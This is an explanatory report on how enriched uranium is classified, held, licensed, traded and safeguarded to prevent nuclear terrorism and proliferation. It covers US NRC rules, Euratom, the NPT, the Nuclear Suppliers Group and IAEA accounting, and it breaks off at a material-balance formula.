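# Controls on enriched uranium and the prevention of nuclear terrorism

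## What enriched uranium is and why controls centre on it

Enriched uranium is uranium with a larger share of the isotope uranium-235 than the 0.7% found in nature. Most nuclear power stations run on it. States make nuclear weapons from two materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. A terrorist group could hardly produce either, so governments try to stop such groups from obtaining existing material. They use licences, trade conditions, accounting, guards and criminal law, and some have got rid of all their weapons-usable material.

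### Enrichment and its legal bands

Isotopes are forms of one element whose atoms differ in mass. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which contributes little directly to a reactor's output; the energy comes mainly from splitting atoms of uranium-235. The two are chemically identical, so enrichment plants exploit the slight difference in mass, and today nearly all of them use gas centrifuges to do it. Most reactors need fuel of 3–5%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the industry's trade body. Regulators sort uranium by its share of uranium-235:

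| Name | Share of uranium-235 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | Feed for enrichment plants; fuel for a few reactor types |
| Low-enriched uranium (LEU) | Above 0.7%, below 20% | Power reactors, mostly at up to 5% |
| High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the upper part of LEU | 5% to 20% | Research reactors; many new reactor designs |
| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | 20% and above | Naval reactors, some research reactors, weapons |
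| Weapon-grade uranium, the top of the HEU band | Usually above 90% | Weapons; some naval and research reactors |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon-grade goes into the first few per cent, because at that stage the plant is still handling a large amount of uranium-238. Ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already had much more of that work done than the figure of 5% suggests. That is why, as the World Nuclear Association explains, governments regard enrichment plants as sensitive and supervise them closely even when every customer is a power company.

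### Why the line is at 20%

Uranium becomes more useful for weapons gradually as its enrichment rises, with no abrupt physical change at 20%. American officials chose that threshold in 1954 because they needed a cutoff.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech the previous December, President Eisenhower had offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The United States was about to export research reactors, which produce neutrons for science and medicine rather than electricity. Its National Security Council wanted their fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but there was no official definition of weapons grade. Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, was given the task of defining it. Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* reconstructs his reasoning from his memorandum. Hafstad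 judged uranium enriched to up to 10% safe to export in any quantity. He considered enrichment between 10% and 20% acceptable if no single country held more than a set amount. Research reactors perform better with more highly enriched fuel, so the 20% limit was a compromise between performance and the risk that the fuel could be used in weapons.

That rule's cap on quantity assumed that customers would want very small reactors, and when they bought bigger ones, a single reactor could strain it. In 1958 the United States abandoned the rule's enrichment limit, and by 1978 it had exported almost 18 tons of HEU as research reactor fuel. The Soviet Union also exported HEU fuel, and both countries used reactors to win allies. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) counts about forty countries without nuclear weapons that received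 weapon-grade fuel from one or the other.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, prompted the United States to revive the 20% limit for new exports, though nobody brought back the cap on quantity. In 1978 the United States began a programme to redesign research reactor fuel to fit under the limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material, included the 20% threshold in its first safeguards glossary in 1980. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the glossary classed uranium enriched to 20% or more as "direct-use material". Uranium below that level counted as needing further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

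The argument for the 20% threshold is stronger than its origins suggest. Lowering the enrichment of fresh fuel makes it less attractive to a bomb-maker but leaves more plutonium in the spent fuel, because uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a reactor. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, weighed both risks in reviewing the case for fuel enriched to just under 20%. That review covers research reactors and does not settle whether the same threshold suits power reactors that would burn HALEU in far larger amounts. Several physicists and the American Nuclear Society (2024) are in open dispute over this.

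### Why a terrorist group could not make its own

Enrichment is a heavy industry. It is measured in separative work units (SWU), and a year's fuel for one large reactor takes about 140,000 SWU. Urenco, a European company, runs a plant in New Mexico that produces about 4.3 million SWU a year, and has invested about $5 billion in it, according to Power Magazine. Construction of an extension half the plant's size began in August 2026. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), the extension is due to start production in 2032 and reach full capacity in 2036.

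Even the United States has been unable to enrich uranium for military purposes since 2013. *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor, estimates that the programme to restore that ability will cost about $140 billion through 2105. The difficulty is partly legal, because uranium for defence must come from plants that are not bound by peaceful-use commitments to other countries, and no American plant now qualifies.

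A weapons programme also needs less than commercial figures suggest. Researchers from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, list the world's enrichment plants in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. By their figures, Pakistan's plant at Kahuta has about 1% of the New Mexico plant's capacity, and North Korea's known plant has less than half of 1%. But both are still purpose-built installations run by governments. The National Academies' *The Risks Associated with Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* (2024), a chapter of a study by the main US scientific advisory body, concludes that building and operating such facilities is beyond non-state groups.

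A group that used plutonium instead of enriched uranium would need access to two large facilities rather than one: a reactor, where plutonium forms in the fuel, and a reprocessing plant, which separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

The National Academies consider acquiring enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) the most difficult step for a group trying to make a crude nuclear device. They think a group that obtained HEU already made by a state might be able to find the expertise to build one. If they are right, controlling the material does more to prevent nuclear terrorism than controlling knowledge could, since much of the general knowledge has been public for decades.

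A "dirty bomb" needs no enriched uranium. A nuclear explosive releases energy through a chain reaction and could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people in a major city. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosive, or some other means, to scatter radioactive material. The likelier ingredients are substances such as caesium-137 and cobalt-60, which hospitals and industry use and often guard less well than enriched uranium. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) describes contamination over perhaps several city blocks, a long and costly clean-up, possibly some deaths, and fear that persists after the clean-up. In November 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to look in a Moscow park, and the authorities dug up a small explosive package containing caesium-137. Even strict uranium controls would not have prevented this. The UN's definition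 of nuclear terrorism covers both kinds of attack, so claims about how well "nuclear terrorism" has been prevented need to be read carefully.

### Who holds the material and who makes it

*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the beginning of 2025. Russia held 680 tonnes and the United States 476, together 93% of the total. France, Britain and China came next with 29, 23 and 14 tonnes.

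About 1,100 tonnes of the total were in weapons or available for them. Most of the remaining 140 tonnes is also military. The United States keeps about 85 tonnes in reserve for the reactors of its submarines and aircraft carriers, and India's 6 tonnes are also for naval fuel. That leaves at most about 49 tonnes, some 4% of the world's HEU, for research reactors and similar uses or waiting to be diluted into LEU. By contrast, some 430 of the world's roughly 570 tonnes of separated plutonium are not available for weapons, largely because several countries extracted plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel.

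These estimates are loose. The margin of error for Russia's weapons HEU is plus or minus 120 tonnes, which is more than the combined holdings of every country other than Russia and the United States. The IAEA accounts for HEU in "significant quantities" of 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, the amount from which it cannot rule out that a weapon could be made. No outsider could notice a loss of that size in a stock known so roughly, so only the holder's own records could show it.

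*Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, reports that HEU or separated plutonium remains in 24 countries. Most have very little, but the amount a thief would need is small compared with a national stockpile.

Commercial enrichment is even more concentrated. The plants listed in the SIPRI appendix add up to about 29 million SWU a year for Russia's state company Rosatom, 17.5 million for Urenco, 10.5 to 11.5 million for China and 7.5 million for the French company Orano. The World Nuclear Association's figures for 2022 differ slightly (27.1 million for Rosatom and 8.9 million for China's state company CNNC), but they also show that all other commercial suppliers together made up less than 1% of the total. With so few sellers, a handful of governments can set conditions for nearly every buyer.

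That may loosen somewhat. In 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian LEU, with waivers until 2028, and Western capacity is growing to fill the gap. Orano is enlarging its French plant by a third and has applied to build another in Tennessee. Two newcomers, General Matter and Global Laser Enrichment, have plans for a site in Kentucky, and Urenco and the American company Centrus both intend to make HALEU by the tonne. Nearly all of this is happening in countries that already enrich, so for now it increases the number of sites to guard more than the number of states with the technology.

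### States that want weapons, and everyone else

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) kept them and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire them. In return they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, on condition that the IAEA could check how they used it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea has withdrawn.

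The bargain is under strain. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after the 2015 and 2022 conferences had each failed over a different regional issue (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over every part of the bargain, including disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

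The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, are aimed at governments, although people often take them for protection against terrorists. Operators keep detailed records of their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what is there, using seals, cameras and samples. The World Nuclear Association's *Safeguards to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation* likens the system to financial auditing. Like an audit, safeguards can reveal that something is missing but don't physically prevent theft. The state where the material is located is responsible for nuclear security, which means protecting the material from thieves, smugglers and saboteurs.

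A country can do well at protecting its uranium from theft and badly at complying with safeguards, or the reverse. Iraq accepted inspections at its declared sites while it secretly built enrichment equipment elsewhere, which better security against theft would not have prevented. Another state may account to the IAEA for all its material and still guard it poorly. Well under 1% of the world's HEU was under international safeguards at the start of 2025. Almost all the rest belonged to states that already had nuclear weapons, where inspectors would have little reason to look for a secret weapons programme but theft would matter as much as anywhere.

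Still, the two efforts help each other. Accurate accounting can reveal missing material whether a government or an employee took it, and thieves have fewer places to steal HEU from when fewer states make it. Iran's stockpile shows that the same material can raise both concerns. The IAEA estimated in May 2025 that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026, and by March 2026 the SIPRI appendix listed that stock as "unsafeguarded".

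### Stolen, bought or given

A group that cannot make HEU can get it in three ways, and different controls bear on each.

Guards, fences and access rules are there to stop theft. Outsiders might attack a store or a shipment, but the National Academies give particular weight to insiders, whose jobs already take them past the barriers. This is why staff are vetted and accounts of the material must be precise enough to show when some is missing. Removing the material from a site is more reliable than either measure, because it leaves nothing there to steal.

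Buyers might try to order material openly through a front company, or they might turn to the black market. An open order is subject to licensing, under which a regulator decides who may hold the material, and export controls, under which a government approves each foreign sale. The seller, or someone further up the chain, has usually stolen black-market material, so a purchase depends on an earlier failure of security. Criminal law, police work and radiation detectors at borders provide a second chance to intercept the stolen material, and a smuggler looking for a customer has to risk talking to strangers.

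A government could give terrorists enriched uranium or a weapon. The NPT and safeguards reduce this risk indirectly by limiting the number of states with anything to give. Beyond that, the main obstacle is fear of discovery. Investigators can analyse a captured weapon, or the debris of an exploded one, to narrow down where it came from, and a government that expects them to succeed must consider the risk of retaliation. The National Academies think it highly unlikely that terrorists would obtain a finished weapon from a state's arsenal, but that war, instability, corruption or a financial crisis could lead a state to help with a cruder one.

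This kind of deterrence requires a government that controls its stocks and has something to lose. The National Academies say this might no longer be true after an economic collapse in Pakistan or the fall of the Kim regime in North Korea. Material could then leave a state store without any leader deciding to hand it over, and the threat of retaliation would do little to stop an unpaid guard from stealing it.

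## Who may own, make and sell enriched uranium under national law

Nobody may hold enriched uranium until a regulator has agreed, whereas people may buy and keep most goods unless a law forbids it. Applicants must therefore show beforehand that the material will be safe with them, and prosecutors can charge someone with unlicensed possession without proving what the uranium was for.

Countries disagree about whether private companies should own the material at all. For preventing theft, ownership matters much less than physical possession.

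### The American licence rule

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classes plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as "special nuclear material". Section 2077 of the act, as codified in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids anyone to acquire, own, possess, transfer, import or export this material without a licence. The ban covers uranium at any level of enrichment, whether below or above the 20% line between LEU and HEU.

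The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, issues the licences. It must refuse any licence that would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. Congress also set conditions for every licence in the U.S. Code. Holders have only the rights stated in the licence, and they may not build a nuclear weapon. The government may take the material back if Congress declares war or a national emergency.

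Until 1964 the US government owned all the special nuclear material in the country, and power companies leased their reactor fuel from it. Congress ended compulsory government ownership on 26 August 1964. After 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, could supply this material to power reactors only by sale, and it had to end their remaining leases by mid-1973.

The 1964 law also widened the ban on unlicensed activities, which had covered only material belonging to the United States. Congress extended it to all special nuclear material and added owning and acquiring to the acts that need a licence. The government therefore kept control of the material even though it gave up title. Private ownership did not make fuel easier to steal, because companies had already been keeping leased fuel in their plants.

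### Owning, holding, making and transferring

American law treats owning, making and selling enriched uranium as separate acts, and permission to own it is by far the easiest to get. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material* reproduces the NRC's detailed rules, which are in Part 70 of its regulations. A "specific" licence goes to a named applicant after a review, whereas a "general" licence takes effect without an application. Section 70.20 gives everyone a general licence to own special nuclear material in any quantity, but not to possess, use or move it. An investment fund could therefore own a tonne of reactor fuel if a company with a specific licence stored it.

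Further rules apply to production, which Part 70 defines to include refining special nuclear material or separating it from other substances. Its definition of an enrichment facility covers the whole plant, the separating equipment and important parts specially designed for that equipment. The definition excludes laboratory equipment used only for experiments or analysis, though any enriched uranium in that equipment still needs a licence.

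Anyone transferring enriched uranium to another licence holder must first verify that the recipient's licence covers the material's type, form and quantity, according to the eCFR. The uranium is thus supposed to pass only between licence holders, which is the main obstacle for a front company trying to buy it openly. Such a company also could not get round the rule by quietly taking over a licensed firm. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Inalienability of licenses*, the NRC must consent in writing before a licence can pass to a new holder, even through a change in who controls the company. Licence holders must also tell the NRC if they or their parent companies enter bankruptcy.

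Licensing depends on the regulator finding out who the applicant really is. In 2007 undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office took only weeks to obtain a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the name of a company that did not exist. The licence was for small industrial radioactive sources of the kind that might go into a dirty bomb. The NRC tightened its checks on new applicants afterwards. The same deception would be much harder for an applicant seeking a large quantity of enriched uranium, who faces a far longer review with inspectors on site. But the episode showed that a seller who checks a buyer's licence learns only that the regulator approved the buyer, and the regulator may have been deceived.

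Part 70 also leaves most of the American material that terrorists would want, including nearly all of the country's HEU, outside the NRC's licensing system. It exempts the Energy Department's main contractors when they work at government sites or on nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department when it holds material at the President's direction. Most of the HEU that the NRC does license is at two private plants, which process it mainly into naval reactor fuel. The Energy Department sets the security rules for its own sites and checks that its contractors follow them. It has more expertise in guarding weapons material than anyone else in the country, but it lacks the independence of an outside regulator.

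### Americans who help to produce material abroad

Section 2077 also bans taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad. The ban covers an American engineer who helps another country enrich uranium, even if no uranium enters or leaves the United States. Such work is lawful only if a cooperation agreement between governments specifically authorises it or the Energy Secretary approves it. Before approving it, the Secretary must find that the activity will not harm American interests, get the State Department's agreement, and consult the NRC and the Departments of Commerce and Defense. In 2004 Congress broadened the ban from production to "development or production", so that it also covers people who help at the design stage.

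The Energy Department runs this system through a regulation called Part 810, which lists countries to which Americans may provide most civilian reactor technology and assistance without individual approval. The Energy Secretary added Thailand on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, and the department presented the decision as a way to open new markets for American companies. Providing enrichment technology requires specific approval for every country, including those on the list.

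Transfers to China and Russia face additional checks. The Energy Department must consult the intelligence agencies before deciding. It must also normally notify Congress at least 14 days before approving the transfer of a technology it has classed as critical. The stated concern is that civilian technology will end up in a naval propulsion or weapons programme. Part 810 therefore controls what states can do, and it affects the risk of terrorism only indirectly.

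### A licence for an enrichment plant

On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build and run a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, its first licence for a new commercial enrichment plant in more than a decade. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) describes the review. NRC staff produced a safety evaluation and an environmental impact statement, and the agency found that the company met its requirements for safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. ("Safeguards" here means the company's own system for controlling and accounting for its material.)

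The licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year, about 40% more than Urenco's existing plant in New Mexico. The licensed plant is designed to process depleted uranium, the leftovers of earlier enrichment, which the Energy Department stores at Paducah. Its fuel would contain at most 8% uranium-235, which is within the HALEU range but well below the nearly 20% that many new reactor designs need. The company has not yet decided whether to invest.

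Laser enrichment has been controversial because some physicists fear that other countries could copy it in plants small enough to hide. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the NRC to require every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence to formally assess such risks. The NRC refused in 2013, saying that its existing rules dealt with them. Those rules restrict who can learn the technology and require companies to protect their material. They are less suited to judging how a commercial success in Kentucky might influence a government elsewhere. That question concerns foreign policy more than plant safety, which is a reason for the government to answer it, though perhaps not through the NRC.

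### Faster licensing since 2025

The Paducah review took 16 months, about half as long as earlier NRC reviews of commercial enrichment plants. Congress called for quicker licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and on 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the agency to speed up and to revise its regulations wholesale.

One result is a rule on contested hearings, at which opponents can challenge an application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the NRC wants to finish most hearings in about a year. A hearing will begin as soon as practicable after the agency accepts an objection for argument, without waiting for the staff to complete their technical review. The rule does not change the standards for getting a licence, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can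 read the staff's conclusions.

A broader proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, would let companies start building most kinds of fuel plant before getting a licence, at their own financial risk. It excludes enrichment plants because the Atomic Energy Act requires a licence before their construction starts. The NRC published the proposal on 24 June 2026 and plans to publish the final version on 18 December, according to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026).

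Two parts of the proposal matter more for security than the pace of reviews. The first concerns "pilot fuel lines", small plants that would make fuel for test reactors under an Energy Department programme. The proposal would write into Part 70 that they need no NRC licence as long as they operate non-commercially. If a pilot line later went commercial, the NRC would review only the points on which the Energy Department's approval fell short of NRC requirements. More private companies would then handle enriched uranium under the supervision of a department that is also responsible for getting the new reactors running.

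The second is a simpler route to a licence for reprocessing plants. In 2009 NRC staff identified 23 gaps between the existing regulations and what would be needed to license such plants safely. The NRC now proposes that each applicant work out which gaps apply to its design and explain how it will address them. The agency argues that this suits technologies whose details are not yet known, and it has asked for comments on whether to write the gaps into the rule instead. Leaving them to applicants would make the outcome depend heavily on how closely staff question each applicant, at a time when the agency has orders to move faster.

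### Europe's public ownership

The European Union still has the public ownership of enriched uranium that the United States abandoned in 1964. Under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty of 1957, "special fissile materials", which include enriched uranium, are the property of the European Atomic Energy Community, whose members are the EU's member states. Article 87 gives lawful holders an unlimited right to use and consume the material, so in ordinary business a power company can use its fuel much as if it owned it. The Community owns only material subject to its own safeguards, which excludes material for military purposes, so France owns the uranium for its weapons.

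The treaty's control over sales has more practical effect. The treaty set up a Supply Agency with first option on nuclear material produced in the Community and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. In practice, buyers and sellers negotiate directly and send the contract to the agency, which must sign it to make it valid. Companies that have their own uranium enriched and returned to them generally need only notify the agency.

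The Supply Agency was created to give all users fair access to fuel when governments expected uranium to be scarce. It is now more concerned about dependence on Russia. In May 2025 the European Commission said it wanted to use the agency's power over contracts to restrict new purchases of Russian uranium. No American body has an equivalent power over ordinary domestic sales. The NRC checks whether the buyer may hold the material, but does not approve the contract or its price.

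The European arrangement adds less protection against theft than public ownership might suggest, because the Community legally owns the fuel in European plants but does not guard it. The agency's files and the accounts that Euratom's inspectors check give a public authority a good view of who holds what material. But the member states license the plants and arrange the guards, and their practices vary.

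### Britain, India and China

Britain was part of this system until it left Euratom in 2020, and Euratom's ownership of material in the country lapsed at the end of that year. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires an enrichment plant to have a site licence, now issued by the Office for Nuclear Regulation. It requires a separate government permit to enrich uranium or to extract uranium or plutonium from spent fuel. Ministers can therefore refuse an activity on policy grounds even when the regulator is satisfied that the site would be safe.

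India had a state monopoly on nuclear power until December 2025, when parliament passed the SHANTI Act. Private companies can now apply for licences to build, own and run nuclear power stations. The act reserves enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production for the central government and institutions it wholly owns, but it lets the government open enrichment to licensed companies up to a level it chooses. Even if the government set that level at 5%, companies could do much of the work needed to make more highly enriched uranium.

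China's Atomic Energy Law, the country's first general statute on nuclear energy, took effect on 15 January 2026. It ranks above 1987 regulations that already required organisations to have a licence to hold nuclear material. State companies enrich the uranium, so one part of the state licenses another. This need not mean that the material is less well guarded, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence of how strictly the regulator treats a company that the government also depends on for fuel and weapons material.

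### The American ban on Russian uranium

American law limits where a company licensed to hold enriched uranium can buy it. The Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act, which President Biden signed in May 2024, bans imports of unirradiated low-enriched uranium produced in Russia or by a Russian company. The Energy Department can waive the ban if a reactor or an American nuclear company has no other viable source, or if the import is in the national interest. The Act caps annual imports under these waivers at about 477 tonnes in 2024, falling to 459 tonnes in 2027. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting its own exports to the United States.

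Congress wanted to reduce Russia's income and American dependence on a hostile supplier. It was not trying to prevent terrorism, because the uranium would have gone to licensed buyers and been guarded like any other fuel. Earlier purchases from Russia had served security directly. From 1993 to 2013, much of the Russian fuel in American reactors came from HEU taken out of dismantled weapons, and each purchase of it left less HEU to steal.

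The remaining waivers end on 1 January 2028, two years before the Paducah plant is due to start production (Mercer, 2026, *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*). American reactor operators bought 12.7 million SWU of enrichment in 2025, and Russia supplied roughly a quarter of it, according to Mercer. The shortage is worse for HALEU, because Russia was the only commercial supplier when many American developers designed their reactors around it. In 2022, TerraPower delayed the start of its first reactor by at least two years after deciding that it could no longer rely on Russian fuel. The ban thus gives American companies a strong reason to make HALEU themselves.

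### An example: making and selling HALEU in the United States

Suppose that an American company wants to enrich uranium to just under 20% and sell it to a developer that is building a commercial reactor in the United States. The main permissions are these:

| Who needs it | Permission | What the authorities check |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment company | NRC licence to build and run the plant, before construction starts | Safety, guards, material accounting, environmental effects, and money for eventual dismantling |
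| Enrichment company | Authority in that licence to enrich to nearly 20% and to hold the planned quantity | Whether the plant's safety, security and accounting are adequate for HALEU |
| Enrichment company and its staff | Security clearances for classified enrichment technology | Foreign influence over the company; the background of each employee with access |
| Enrichment company | Part 810 approval, if it shares the technology with foreign partners or certain foreign staff | Whether the transfer would harm American interests |
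| Fuel manufacturer | NRC licence to hold HALEU and turn it into fuel | Much the same as for the enrichment plant |
| Shipper | NRC-approved transport container | Whether the container would withstand an accident and prevent a chain reaction |
| Reactor developer | NRC licence to hold the fuel | Whether the developer can use, guard and account for that type, form and quantity |
| Reactor developer | NRC licence to build and operate the reactor | Reactor safety, security, environmental effects, foreign control and finances |

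The developer does not have to apply for anything to own the uranium. It could take title at the enrichment plant and leave the material with the fuel manufacturer until its own site was ready. The reactor needs separate permission because the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from making, possessing or using one without a licence. The NRC often combines that licence with permission to hold the fuel. Before each delivery, the sender checks that the recipient's licence covers the material being shipped. If the developer were abroad, the seller would also need an export licence, and the two governments would normally need a cooperation agreement.

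An enrichment company licensed to make ordinary reactor fuel must ask the NRC to amend its licence before it enriches uranium to a higher level. The American company Centrus did this before the agency approved HALEU production at its Ohio plant in 2021. The security requirements also change. Part 70 sorts special nuclear material into three categories, with the strictest protection for Category I. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 fall into Category III if the enrichment is below 10%, and into Category II if it is between 10% and 20%. At just under 20% enrichment, about 50 kilograms of uranium contain that much uranium-235.

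No quantity of HALEU falls in Category I, because for uranium that category starts at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 enriched to 20% or more. A site with several tonnes enriched to 19.75% can therefore be in a lower category than one with a few kilograms of HEU. Whether this is sensible depends on how useful HALEU would be to a bomb-maker, which the physicists and the American Nuclear Society disagree about.

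The developer could postpone much of this by first building a test reactor under the Energy Department's programme, with fuel from a pilot line. The department, instead of the NRC, would then authorise the non-commercial work. The developer would still need an NRC licence to sell electricity from a later commercial reactor, but a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets it rely on the earlier approval as evidence that its design is safe.

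The developer never has to show that its reactor could not run on less enriched fuel. American regulators now assess each site separately, and no one limits how much HALEU the country's reactors may hold in total. In 1954, by contrast, Lawrence Hafstad thought fuel enriched to this level acceptable for export only if no single country accumulated too much of it.

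## Conditions on trade between states, and the accounting behind them

If an American company sells fuel enriched to 5% to a power company in a country without nuclear weapons, that country's regulator will license the buyer, as the NRC licenses holders in the United States. But the US government has no authority over a foreign regulator, and its officials cannot enter a foreign power station at will to check that the fuel is still there. The exporting government therefore sets conditions before the fuel leaves, and IAEA inspectors later check what happened to it.

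### What the treaty asks of the seller

Article III.2 of the NPT sets the basic condition. Members may not supply enriched uranium, or equipment specially designed to process, use or make it, to any country without nuclear weapons unless the uranium will be under IAEA safeguards. The duty falls on the seller, so it also affects countries that never joined the treaty but want to buy from members.

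The article does not specify which equipment counts. A group of exporting countries called the Zangger Committee, after its first chairman, drew up a list that the IAEA published in 1974. The committee's account of its work, in a United Nations conference paper (2005), lists three conditions for sales to countries outside the treaty. The buyer may not use the material in nuclear explosives, must accept safeguards on it, and may re-export it only to a country that also accepts safeguards. These conditions applied only to the goods sold and the material made with them, so a country outside the NPT could buy safeguarded reactor fuel and still run its own plant without inspections.

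### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters, including France, which had not yet joined the NPT, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on common guidelines in 1977 and sent them to the IAEA for publication in 1978, according to a guide by VERTIC, a London treaty-verification organisation, titled *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The group now has 48 member states.

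The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) include a "trigger list", so called because ordering anything on it triggers the conditions. It covers uranium and plutonium above small quantities, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and parts "especially designed or prepared" for them. It also covers related software and technical know-how, unless the information is already public or comes from basic research.

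For the fuel in the example, the buyer's government must formally rule out any use in a nuclear explosive. It must have safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, not only on the American shipment. This requirement, which the group has imposed since 1992, closes the gap left by the Zangger conditions. The buyer's government must also protect the fuel to a level agreed with the supplier, and pass it on only to someone who makes the same promises. If the goods were weapons-usable material or enrichment equipment, the original supplier would also have to consent to the resale.

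One clause mentions terrorism directly. Suppliers should authorise a sale only when they are satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons or "be diverted to acts of nuclear terrorism". The clause sets no test, so each government decides for itself what evidence is enough. The promise about guards is more concrete, because the supplier can hold the buyer to a specified level of protection.

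The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do not bind governments as a treaty would. They mostly use the word "should", and each member carries them out through its own export laws. A company can be prosecuted under those laws for exporting without a licence, but a government that approves a sale against the guidelines risks only objections from other members. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from the condition that buyers have safeguards on all their nuclear material. China has kept supplying reactors to Pakistan, which does not meet that condition either, arguing that it promised the reactors before joining the group in 2004.

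Because the arrangement was informal, a few exporters could agree on it quickly, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty or for buyers to accept it. But any change needs unanimous consent, so a single member can block either a tighter or a looser rule.

### The American agreement and the export licence

The United States adds its own requirements. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, it normally needs a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, lists nine criteria for these "123 agreements". Several repeat the suppliers' guidelines by requiring safeguards, adequate guards and no military use. Others give the United States continuing rights over the material. The buyer needs American consent to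 enrich it further, reprocess it or send it to a third country. If a buyer without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand everything back.

These rights attach to the material itself. They also cover plutonium that forms in the fuel and uranium that passes through an American-supplied plant. A single fuel rod can carry obligations to several governments, for example if the uranium came from Australia and an American plant enriched it. Accountants in the buyer's country must track all these obligations.

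Section 123 requires Congress to review each agreement, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in a briefing on the Saudi negotiations. The review lasts 90 days of continuous session, and an agreement that meets all nine criteria then takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents in practice need two-thirds of both chambers. The president may also exempt an agreement from a criterion, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. Congress approved the agreement with India this way in 2008.

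The seller still needs an export licence for the fuel. The NRC issues it after the State Department has given the executive branch's view of whether the export would harm American security. The president can overrule the NRC. In 1980 its commissioners voted unanimously against sending fuel to India's Tarapur power station because India would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants, but President Carter approved the shipment. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate let the shipment go ahead by 48 votes to 46.

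### How inspectors check what the buyer does

Safeguards begin before the fuel arrives, when the buyer's government gives the IAEA the design of the power station. The two sides divide the station into areas where they can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The exporting and importing governments both report the shipment, and if the exporter's report lists more uranium than the importer's, inspectors investigate the difference.

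The operator then records every movement, and its government forwards the figures to the IAEA. The operator usually stops about once a year to take inventory, and inspectors check the result. They count items, weigh some of them, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. They check a random selection, because verifying every container would take too long.

Between visits, the IAEA uses seals and cameras. A broken or replaced seal shows inspectors that somebody may have opened the container, though a seal would not delay a thief for long. Cameras record activity in places where material should not move. When a seal is intact and the camera record has no gaps, the last measurement still holds, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again.

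For fresh HEU, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity (25 kilograms of contained uranium-235) within a month. For LEU, which would need further enrichment for use in a weapon, a significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and the goal is detection within a year. If inspectors find a serious discrepancy that the government cannot explain, the director general reports it to the IAEA's board, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council. The agency has no power to seize material or arrest anyone.

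### What a gap in the accounts can show

At a power station, accounting is mostly counting, because reactor fuel comes in large sealed assemblies with serial numbers. It is much harder at a plant that handles uranium as gas, powder or liquid. Some sticks to pipes and filters, some goes out with the waste, and every scale has an error. There the accountants calculate a balance:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

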